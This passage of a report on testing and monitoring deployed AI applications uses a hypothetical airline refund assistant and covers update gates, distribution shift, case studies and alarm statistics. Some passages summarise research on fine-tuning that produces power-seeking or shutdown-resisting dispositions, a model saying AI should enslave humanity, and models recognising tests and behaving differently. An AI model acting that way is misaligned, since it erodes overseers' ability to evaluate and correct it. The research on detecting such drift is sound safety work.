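The airline can instead decide before an update which kinds of answer must not get worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies using other firms' models set up compatibility gates. The company writes down the behaviour it requires, with numerical limits, groups its test cases by the kind of harm a failure would do, and scores each group separately. If any group misses its limit, the gate blocks the update until someone reviews it.

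For the refund assistant, the gates might be as follows.

| Group of cases | Requirement for a new version |
|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary cases | Accuracy passes the one-point margin |
| 150 bereavement-fare cases | No new serious errors |
| 100 bookings made through travel agents | Every passenger goes to a human agent |
| 50 passengers who plead or threaten | No promise of a refund that isn't due |
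| All replies | The website can read and display them |

Comparing groups of conversations separately matters because the average can improve even when results for one group get much worse. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 30 on bereavement fares. If the new version got ten more of these wrong and eleven more of the others right, overall accuracy would go up.

More gates also mean more false alarms. If a sound version has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent gates, it has about a 60% chance of passing all ten. When a version fails a gate, the team should therefore look more closely, including by repeating the runs, before abandoning the update.

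Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and login code held up well across versions, but tasks requiring a strict output format did not. Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript where the task required Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. The researchers also suspected a silent update when a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. With so few runs, random variation is at least as good an explanation. Chishti and colleagues chose their limits by intuition, and they list how to set them as an unsolved problem.

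### How small losses accumulate

A margin that is reasonable for one update can be dangerous when the airline applies it repeatedly. If the airline compares each version only with the one before, ten updates could each lower accuracy by one point and pass the test, taking accuracy from 94% to 84%. The assistant would then give 3,200 wrong answers a week instead of 1,200.

The chance of accepting a worse version depends on the rule for passing. If the whole interval must lie above −1, a version that is one point worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing. If the airline rejects a version only when the drop is statistically significant, the same version passes about 78% of the time with 1,000 cases. Smaller losses can still build up under the stricter rule, even with a bigger test. With 20,000 cases, a version half a point worse would pass about three times in four, because the test could show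 that the loss was less than one point.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software that diagnoses disease. A new version was allowed to be up to five points worse at detecting sick patients or at clearing healthy ones, as long as it was better at the other task. In one simulation, the maker kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In another, the proposals improved for a while, then repeatedly declined and recovered.

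| Rule for approving a new version | Sick patients detected at the end, alternating losses | Sick patients detected at the end, mixed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never approve one | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version only with the latest one let performance fall by about seven points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original prevented this decline but worked poorly in the second simulation, because a new version could lose most of the gains made since the original and still match it. Comparing with every approved version, under a statistical rule that also limited false approvals, worked well in both simulations.

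These results came from simulations with a stable population of patients. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the versions change over time, even the strictest rule approved bad updates, and it was slower to adopt large improvements. They say the rules they designed to control errors can't do so indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. To control errors and keep that benefit, they suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule for the updates in between.

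The airline can get most of this protection by comparing each new version with both the reference version and the previous one, a practice borrowed from drug manufacturing. It should replace the reference version only with one that has proved better. A replacement that is merely non-inferior could be slightly worse, and later versions could then decline further from that lower level.

Once the provider has retired the reference model, the airline can compare new versions only with the replies it saved from that model. If it instead adds up the changes from ten separate comparisons, their errors accumulate. If each comparison is uncertain by 1.6 points, the total change would be uncertain by about 5.2 points either way.

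### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The airline might use 6,000 conversations in which its agents handled refunds well. This could improve the assistant's answers about refunds, but it also changes the model's internal numbers, which affect everything else the model does.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites two results that show why this comparison matters. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give disturbing answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humanity.

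Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford, wanted to know how small a side effect a test could detect. The method resembles checking that a laboratory scale gives the same reading when an object is weighed twice and the right reading for a known weight. The main test used 30 questions about self-interest, each worded six ways, to check whether a model would turn down money, access or independence that its task did not require. Another 30 questions covered whether it accepted being stopped or modified, and 35 were harmful requests that it should refuse. A separate AI model labelled the answers.

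The first step was to compare each model with itself. Every model answered every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers was noise. Across 40 comparisons on self-interest, the average difference was 0.6 points, and the typical size of a difference was about 3 points. Two of the 40 intervals excluded zero, which is what chance alone would produce. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers and little from the AI labeller, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better labeller.

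Kaplan next calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. With reasoning on, the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the desired answer to the self-interest questions about 95% of the time, and the smallest detectable change was about 3 points. When answers varied more, it was 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

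Changes in the rate of rare errors are even harder to detect. Kaplan estimates that distinguishing an error rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. The refund assistant's rate of serious errors is in that range, so the airline can't rely on 1,000 paired cases to detect a doubling.

Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen on 6,000 medical questions, replacing known amounts of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan always compared these copies with one trained only on correct answers, which separated the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase.

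| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

On the self-interest questions, Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, how often the same fine-tuned model gave the desired answer had already changed by 30 percentage points when 75% of its training answers were harmful. At 75%, it also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

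Kaplan also measured activity inside the model along a direction associated with power-seeking. At the 75% dose, this activity had moved 71% of the way to its value at the full dose. This supports the view that training had changed the model and that reasoning kept the change out of its answers. Even a short stretch of reasoning (256 tokens) reduced the change in behaviour at that dose from 21 points to 5.

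The cause is uncertain. Kaplan found selfish reasoning before an acceptable answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model was not usually reaching a selfish conclusion and then hiding it. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may give the original safety training a chance to take effect. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to reduce the change somewhat, but that result is less certain.

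The study covers only two small models, two subjects (the other was financial advice) and a few kinds of behaviour in chat. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, with far more harmful data than a careful company would use, and did not test closed models or providers' own updates. Most doses had only one training run. Readings also varied by up to 3 points between servers, which affects the results with reasoning on. Replies that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer did not count, which may have hidden some drift.

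Still, the result matters to the airline. Its model did some reasoning before 97% of its test answers, but the other 3% amounts to 600 conversations a week without any reasoning. After fine-tuning, the airline should run its comparison at the usual reasoning setting and again with reasoning off, or as low as the provider allows. It could also train two copies, one only on conversations that a second person had checked and the other on unchecked conversations as well, to see whether the agents' mistakes had done any harm.

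Checking the data carefully may not prevent every side effect. In Kaplan's study, fine-tuning on only correct medical advice lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and used only 35 requests, so the sizes of the drops are rough, but the results agree with what Qi and colleagues found. The airline's comparison should therefore include requests unrelated to refunds.

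### When a test becomes familiar

A fixed set of cases makes versions easy to compare, but it becomes less informative each time engineers use it to revise the assistant. Suppose they read the 30 negative flips and add a sentence to the instructions for each one. If this corrects all 30 and changes no other result, the score rises from 95% to 98%. The assistant might still answer only 95% of new questions correctly, because the added sentences may help with little beyond those 30 cases.

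The airline therefore needs two sets of test cases. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends that the company keep a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and rerun it whenever the model, the prompts, the search method or much of the document collection changes. Such a set is good for catching known faults that return. Zhou also notes that fixed sets go stale, and suggests turning some of the testers' successful attacks into new cases.

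To estimate accuracy, the airline should use a second set of questions that the engineers have not seen. The best source is conversations that took place after they finished the new version, since nobody can have adjusted it to suit them. Feng and colleagues require the same for medical software. The airline should also run the old version on these questions before the provider retires it. Once engineers have read the results, the questions can join the fixed set and a new sample can replace them.

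If the airline fine-tunes a model on past conversations and also tests it on them, the model may repeat answers it has memorised. The airline should keep every conversation about the bookings used for testing out of the training data, because one passenger may have asked the same question three times.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others, which is mildly reassuring. However, the study did not cover a model that hides its behaviour on purpose.

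The refund assistant's tests should at least avoid obvious signs that they are tests. If every test passenger has the same name and a booking number that starts with TEST, the model can distinguish them from real passengers. Real questions, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, are harder to recognise as tests, and the airline can replace names and booking numbers with realistic substitutes to protect passengers' privacy.

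## Checking new users, places and tasks

Running two versions on the same cases can reveal that the software got worse, but it can't reveal that the cases are out of date. The refund assistant could match every hash in its status record and still become unreliable because its passengers, their questions or the law had changed. Its stable status covers only the uses the airline tested, so the airline has to check again when real use moves beyond them.

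### How an unchanged assistant becomes unreliable

The simplest cause is that different people start using the application. Suppose the airline begins advertising to families, who book several tickets at once and ask what happens if only one child falls ill. The fare rules are the same, but the questions are harder than those in the test. A guide for radiologists, *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, calls this kind of change covariate shift.

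The mix of correct answers can change too, which the guide calls prior probability shift. Suppose the assistant is right about 96% of refundable tickets and 91% of non-refundable ones, and 60% of tickets are refundable. Its accuracy is then 94%. If a strike makes 90% of tickets refundable, accuracy rises to 95.5%, although the assistant is no better at either kind of ticket.

A change in the facts does more damage. Suppose a new compensation law lets passengers claim their money back after a delay of three hours instead of five, and nobody updates the assistant's documents. If 2% of conversations are about delays between three and five hours, 400 passengers a week will get a wrong refusal, which is four times the airline's limit for serious errors.

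What counts as a correct answer can change even when the facts stay the same. A regulator might rule that offering a voucher is misleading unless the reply also mentions cash. Passengers would be entitled to the same things as before, but replies that mention only a voucher, which graders used to mark correct, would now be errors. This and the change in the law are both what the radiologists call concept drift, because the same question now needs a different answer. In both cases, the airline has to correct its answer key before it runs more tests, or an assistant that gives the old answer will get full marks.

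Users may also change their behaviour because of the assistant. If a travel forum reports that the assistant is more generous to people who mention a doctor's note, many more people will mention one. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in hospitals. If an alert prompts doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, a model retrained on the records may learn that such patients were never in much danger. The airline could make this mistake if it fine-tuned a model on closed conversations, because a case where the passenger gave up after a wrong refusal would look like one the assistant had settled correctly.

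### A group hidden in the average

Suppose 10% of the assistant's users are flying partly on a partner airline, whose rules differ slightly. The assistant answers 76% of their questions correctly and 96% of everyone else's. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 76% = 94%, the figure in the status record. The airline then signs a bigger partnership deal, and the group grows to 40% of users.

| Per week, out of 20,000 conversations | Group is 10% of users | Group is 40% of users |
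|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to partner-flight passengers | 480 | 1,920 |
| Wrong answers to everyone else | 720 | 480 |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 88% |
| Serious errors, at one per 15 wrong answers | 80 | 160 |

Nobody has changed the software, but wrong answers have doubled and serious errors are well over the limit of 100. Serious errors would have passed the limit once the group reached 17.5% of users.

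The assistant was also never good enough for passengers on partner flights. Even at the start, its serious error rate for them was 1.6%, more than three times the limit, but good results for everyone else hid this. A random test of 1,000 cases would include about 100 partner flights and put accuracy on them at 76%, give or take about 8 points. That is precise enough to reveal the problem, but only if graders record which cases involve a partner. The airline can't examine every group, and if it examines dozens, some will look bad by chance. It should choose a few beforehand, starting with passengers to whom different rules apply.

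### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case of a model that performed worse than expected in a new place comes from American hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

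In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

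The Michigan study compared one hospital system's results with the developer's own figures. It did not track a decline, so it doesn't establish Fosset and colleagues' claim that this model's performance declined as medical practice changed. The model may have suited Michigan poorly from the start. Part of the gap also came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

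*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five of Epic's prediction tools, not only the sepsis model, and reports that they did worse, and less consistently, in outside tests than in Epic's own.

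Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. But the cut-off score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more sepsis cases. All four systems had trained the model locally, so the study doesn't show how well it works without local training.

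The alerts may also have made the model look better than it was. A doctor who sees an alert may order antibiotics and a culture, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, because recorded sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the definition of sepsis affects the model's measured performance. They ran the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing doctors the scores, and then checked the same predictions against three official definitions. Depending on the definition, between 2,366 and 5,832 visits involved sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94. They found no drift over five and a half months.

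Their data also show that the model did worse on one group of patients. With the definition used to train the model, it scored 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department. Most visits were by people the emergency department sent home. Few of them had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them as low risk, which raised the overall score. Thousands of people who only want a link to the claim form could likewise raise the refund assistant's average.

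### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed a system that detects this damage in photographs of the eye and tested it in Thailand, which had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

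MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Google's system, which had been more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, ran into problems in clinics. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as unreadable. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

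The system did much better at diagnosis. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, studied 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of those whose sight was at risk, while the specialists who checked the images detected 84.8%. A system can therefore be accurate in a new place and still serve patients there badly.

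The system continued to perform well in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues checked it after it had screened about 600,000 patients (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025). Roughly once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, they drew a random sample of photographs, and American eye specialists graded them. The final sample had 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly rated 96.4% of the others as not severe. It rated the few severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients still got a referral.

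This is good evidence that an AI system can be accurate over several years of everyday use, although it rests on fewer than 150 severe cases and some of the researchers worked for Google. It is weaker evidence that a system will work in a new place, because the developers trained this one partly on images from Indian hospitals. The accuracy figures also leave out the photographs the system couldn't read, which made up 20.9% of all photographs and 32.5% of those from patients over 60. The specialists found only 13.1% of all photographs unreadable. The airline should therefore record how often the assistant hands each group of passengers to a human agent, as well as how accurately it answers the rest.

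One product's success is weak evidence that another will succeed. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several eye-screening systems in India and found that the share of disease detected ranged from 59.7% to 97.74%.

A sepsis prediction model developed at Duke Health performed well in a different health system. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments there, and it scored between 0.906 and 0.960.

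### Accuracy decay over time

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how models' accuracy changes over time if nobody retrains them. They tested four standard kinds of model on each of 32 datasets, a total of 128 combinations. The datasets covered weather, hospital waiting times, share prices and flight delays at American airports. They trained each model on one year of data, then measured its errors on later data, and repeated this for thousands of random starting dates.

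Performance got worse in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed quickly. A few stayed accurate for several years. On one dataset, a neural network failed after a year while a simple linear model remained accurate, so failure depended on the model as well as on changes in the data.

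The 91% is hard to generalize because the study tested small models that predicted numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, from patterns in past data. It is also only the share of combinations that declined, and doesn't measure how badly they declined. The refund assistant reads its rules from documents that the airline can replace, so it may age more slowly if somebody keeps them current. The study is a good reason to put an expiry date on test results, but it doesn't show what date the airline should choose.

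### Language models in new languages and hospitals

More recent studies have tested language models in new settings. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) adapted a simulated customer-service test covering airlines, shops and telephone companies. They translated it into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino, one part at a time, and ran three models on it.

| What the researchers translated | Average share of tasks completed |
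|---|---|
| Nothing; everything in English | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The descriptions of the tools | 55% |
| The conversation, tools, company rules and data | 51% |

Only two of the three models took the tools test, so that row is not strictly comparable with the others. With everything translated, success rates ranged from 45% in Thai to 58% in Mandarin. Good results on a task in English did not guarantee good results after translation. The model Qwen3 did best on shop tasks in English, at 59%, but worst on them after full translation, at 25%.

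Poor translation may explain some of the loss. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the same test, criticises the earlier work for relying on machine translation, which makes conversations unnatural. Native speakers checked about 1,000 of the translated items for Nguyen and colleagues and found only four errors serious enough to change the correct action or result. But the researchers ran the models before making nearly 2,900 corrections. None of the three models is current, so newer ones may lose less.

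Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Multilingual*, had native speakers review their materials and tested voice agents in 4,500 simulated calls. The agents' task completion rates in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were within 3.2 points of their rate in English, but they did 14.7 points worse in Korean and 8.4 points worse in Mandarin. Much of the trouble came from finding the customer's account. Korean and Chinese callers gave their family name first, as is normal, and the agents often put it in the wrong field. The exact account lookup worked in 81–85% of English calls but in only 26–56% of Korean ones. An airline that tested only how fluently its assistant wrote Korean would miss this fault.

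Hospital studies are similarly mixed. In *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (2026), accuracy ranged from 78.3% to 89.9% across six groups of sites that had supplied no training data. The researchers attribute the variation mainly to differences in the children each site enrolled. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) tests software that looks for signs of self-harm in emergency department notes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.887 at its original hospital, 0.884 at a second and 0.816 at a third, without adjustment for the new sites. At the original hospital, it scored almost the same on later patients, up to 2022.

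Together, these results don't justify assuming that an application will fail in a new place, or that it will work. The size of the loss depended on details, such as the order of names, that an average score from the old setting would not have shown.

### Extending stable status to a new use

If the airline wants to offer the refund assistant in Spanish, it should first compare the new use with the status record and with what it knows about current passengers.

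| | Stable use | Proposed use | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Spanish | Questions written by Spanish speakers |
| Users | Adults who booked directly | The same | Nothing new |
| Task | Refund eligibility and claims | The same | Nothing new |
| Documents | Fare conditions in English | The same English text | Whether the assistant translates legal terms correctly |
| Booking lookup | Mostly one surname | Often two surnames | Whether it finds the booking |
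| Trips with a partner flight | 10% | 40% | Accuracy on these trips alone |

The airline then runs a local test with questions from the new setting. Suppose the assistant gets 88% right in Spanish, compared with 94% in English, but would also have scored 88% in English if 40% of those questions had been about partner flights, as in the Spanish test. The airline should then work on the partner rules before the assistant's Spanish. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes a more general version of this check for hospitals, which compares results on new patients who resemble the original ones before concluding that a model performs worse in a new setting. The explanation helps engineers find the fault, but Spanish-speaking passengers will still get wrong answers 12% of the time until it is fixed.

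If the local test goes well, the next step is a shadow run on live Spanish questions, where the results can differ from the local test's. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, including one of a model that got markedly worse in its first silent trial. They also cite a review that found no formal guidance on how to run such trials, so the airline will have to decide the shadow run's length and pass mark beforehand.

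After the shadow run, the airline can open the Spanish service with an experimental notice while the English service stays stable. The notice has to appear whenever a conversation changes to Spanish, because a passenger may start in English and switch halfway through. Engineers should also keep the Spanish instructions in a separate file. Adding them to the shared instructions would change the English assistant too, and engineers must then compare it with the reference version again.

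The Spanish service counts as stable once it meets the same limit on its own. That takes at least 600 reviewed Spanish conversations with no serious errors, and English conversations don't count towards it.

Adding a task takes more work than adding a language. To have the assistant handle lost luggage, the airline needs different documents, a new answer key and a new list of serious errors, so it should begin testing again with past cases. Passengers will ask about luggage even if the airline hasn't approved that task, so the airline should also test that the assistant passes these questions to a human agent instead of answering them.

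### The cost for small organisations

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital system check the sepsis model locally. A large university hospital can do that, but a small hospital may have nobody who knows how. El Arab and colleagues found that hospitals' ability to evaluate and monitor AI differed greatly, and that most of the evidence came from rich countries. If every small organization must run a full study, some will give up useful software and others will skip the study.

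Reviewing a conversation takes about ten minutes, roughly as long as answering it, so a test of 600 conversations takes about as much work as answering 600 by hand. For a small airline with 400 conversations a week, that is a week and a half of ordinary work, which is reasonable for an assistant it will use for years. But if only ten people a week write in Portuguese, a test of 600 Portuguese conversations takes about as much work as answering those passengers by hand for 60 weeks. The airline should send them to a person instead, if it has one who speaks Portuguese.

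A much smaller test can still catch a bad failure. Suppose the airline reviews 60 local conversations, which takes ten hours, and stops if eight or more answers are wrong. This rule would stop an assistant that is 94% accurate only about 3% of the time, and would let through one that is 76% accurate only about 1% of the time. Sixty cases are too few to show that the serious error rate is below 0.5%, so they don't justify stable status, but they are enough to decide whether a longer trial is worthwhile.

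Adapting the application may also take little work. In *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025), researchers took instructions for writing liver-scan reports to a second hospital. With the original instructions, one model, Kimi K2, scored between 0.615 and 0.673 for credibility. It scored 0.774 after the researchers adjusted the terminology and replaced the examples with 25 local ones.

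Small airlines that use the same supplier could share some of the work. They could write one set of test cases about compensation law, which is the same for all of them, and each could then test only its own fare rules and booking system. An airline that can't afford even that should keep its list of stable uses short.

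## Monitoring a stable application and withdrawing the status

Passengers, fare rules and models keep changing after the airline promotes the refund assistant, so the evidence for its stable status gradually becomes outdated. The airline has to keep checking the assistant, and it should decide in advance which results would lead it to withdraw that status. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI systems that handle personal data, calls monitoring useless without a plan for responding to the results. El Arab and colleagues similarly concluded that monitoring in hospitals was easier to act on when it was tied to a procedure for fixing problems.

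### What to watch

The airline has several sources of information about the live assistant, and each has its own blind spot.

| Signal | Usual delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random conversations, reviewed each week | About a week | Faults in rare topics |
| Fixed test cases, run every night | One night | New kinds of question; rules that changed after staff wrote the answer key |
| Complaints | Days to months | Errors that passengers never notice |
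| Corrections by human agents | Hours to days | Conversations that never reach an agent |
| Changes in incoming requests | Hours | Wrong answers to the usual questions |

The weekly sample is the only one of these that measures how often the assistant gives passengers wrong answers, but it covers 1% of conversations. If the page on bereavement fares goes missing, about six of the 600 passengers affected each week will be in the sample, which raises the expected number of wrong answers from 12 to about 18. A reviewer who only counts errors might attribute the increase to chance, but one who sorts them by topic would see that every bereavement answer was wrong. A nightly test with a few bereavement cases would probably have found the fault already.

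Complaints are hard to interpret even when they arrive. Anthropic at first could not easily tell reports of real faults in Claude Code from routine complaints. Surveys may not help much. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, includes one expert's warning that people ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy.

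Incoming requests are easy to monitor because software can count all 20,000 conversations by language and topic without anyone grading an answer. The share of trips with a partner flight should have its own alarm, perhaps at 15%, because serious errors would exceed the airline's limit if that share reached 17.5%.

The most important outcome is whether passengers get the money they are owed, but the airline learns this last. If claims take six weeks to pay, the assistant will have handled another 120,000 conversations before the first payments reveal a fault. If the assistant wrongly tells a passenger that she has no claim, she may never file one, and the airline will have no outcome to check. Rao and colleagues list late, costly or missing true answers among the main barriers to monitoring. The airline should use payments to check its reviewers' grading and a faster measure to trigger its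 alarm.

### A weekly alarm

In a normal week, 6% of the assistant's answers are wrong, so a sample of 200 contains 12 wrong answers on average. Suppose the airline raises an alarm at 20 or more. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm in any one week is

P(X ≥ 20) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.06^k × 0.94^(200 − k), summed from k = 20 to 200

The Poisson approximation, a common shortcut for counts of rare events, puts this at 2.1%, or one false alarm about every 47 weeks. The exact sum is 1.8%, or one about every 56 weeks. Either way, the airline can expect roughly one false alarm a year.

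If the error rate rises to 10%, the sample will contain 20 wrong answers on average. The alarm then has a 53% chance of going off each week, so it takes 1.9 weeks on average to go off. Each week 800 more passengers than usual get a wrong answer, which adds up to about 1,500 extra passengers before the alarm. If staff need another week to finish grading, the total is about 2,300.

An alarm at 18 would cut the average delay to 1.4 weeks and spare nearly 400 passengers a wrong answer, but false alarms would come every 17 or 18 weeks. That may be worthwhile if investigating an alarm takes a day or two, but may not be if staff start ignoring alarms.

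Smaller rises in the error rate are harder to catch. With one serious error for every 15 wrong answers, the assistant reaches the airline's limit of 100 serious errors a week when 7.5% of its answers are wrong. The alarm at 20 takes almost nine weeks on average to detect a rise to that level. By then about 2,600 extra passengers have had wrong answers, more than with the larger fault.

The alarm also depends on knowing the normal rate. If that rate is really 7%, there will be a false alarm about every 14 weeks. Participants in NIST's workshops also asked whether organisations had established a baseline before looking for departures from it.

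Serious errors need a separate rule because, at a rate of 0.4%, a sample of 200 contains fewer than one on average. Four or more in a week would happen by chance only about once in two years, so a count that high should start an investigation even if the total number of wrong answers looks normal.

### Adding up the evidence

The weekly rule throws away each week's result when the next one begins. Three weeks with 17, 16 and 18 wrong answers would raise no alarm, although together they are well above normal. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess. If x is this week's number of wrong answers, the airline could use

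new total = max(0, old total + x − 14)

and raise an alarm when the total reaches 8. The 14 lies halfway between the 12 errors expected at the normal rate and the 16 expected at 8%. In an ordinary week, the subtraction pulls the total back towards zero. The three weeks above take it to 3, 5 and then 9, so the alarm goes off in the third week.

| True share of wrong answers | Average wait, weekly rule | Average wait, cumulative sum |
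|---|---|---|
| 6% (a false alarm) | 56 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 7.5% | 8.6 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| 10% | 1.9 weeks | 1.9 weeks |

The chart detects the small rise about two weeks sooner, with slightly fewer false alarms, but does no better on the large one. At 7.5%, about 700 fewer passengers get a wrong answer, and no extra reviews are needed.

Both rules assume that staff check once a week. After an update, a manager will want to check every day, and an ordinary significance test repeated daily will eventually give a false alarm. One kind of test that allows continuous checking starts with a score of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.10/0.06, or about 1.67, because a wrong answer is that much more likely at an error rate of 10% than at 6%. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.94, or about 0.96. If the true rate is 6% or lower, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the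 score *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. The weekly rule has about a 61% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

If the assistant is at 10% from the start, the score takes about 270 reviews to reach 20, and staff can act on it mid-week. The test is slower to detect a later rise, because the score shrinks by a factor of about eight in each ordinary week. After ten good weeks, it would take almost another ten to register a rise to 10%. The test suits the first weeks after an update, when the airline can start a fresh score. The cumulative sum is better for the months that follow, because its total cannot fall below zero.

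### When staff act on the warnings

Monitoring can also mislead when agents act on its warnings, because the errors they prevent don't appear in the records as errors. Suppose the airline adds software that flags conversations likely to end in a wrong answer, so that an agent can step in. Of 1,000 flagged conversations, 400 would have ended badly, and agents fix 300 of them. The records then show 100 bad endings, so the software appears to have been right 10% of the time when it was right 40% of the time. The more errors the agents prevent, the less accurate the warnings look. A manager who reads only the records may switch the software off, and the 300 errors will come back.

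The records can also make the assistant look better than it is. If agents grow used to trusting it, they will correct it less often, and the falling correction rate will look like improvement. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, has questioned how much protection doctors provide by checking an AI system's reading of an X-ray (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). A hospital that requires only a brief glance doesn't learn how often its reviewers catch important mistakes.

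The airline can fix much of this by saving what the assistant wrote before any agent stepped in, and grading that. The assistant's errors then count even if the passenger never suffered from them. To learn how whole conversations would have ended without an agent, the airline could leave a random 50 of the flagged ones alone and have staff check them the same day, in time to correct mistakes before a passenger loses money. If the software is as good as it was, about 20 of the 50 should turn out to be wrong.

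Monitoring is harder in hospitals because a doctor who treats a patient after an alert can't also find out what would have happened without treatment, and withholding treatment to find out would usually be indefensible. Rao and colleagues describe research on such feedback between people and AI systems as insufficient. One of their participants asked how monitoring for drift should change when staff act quickly on its results, but the report contains no answer.

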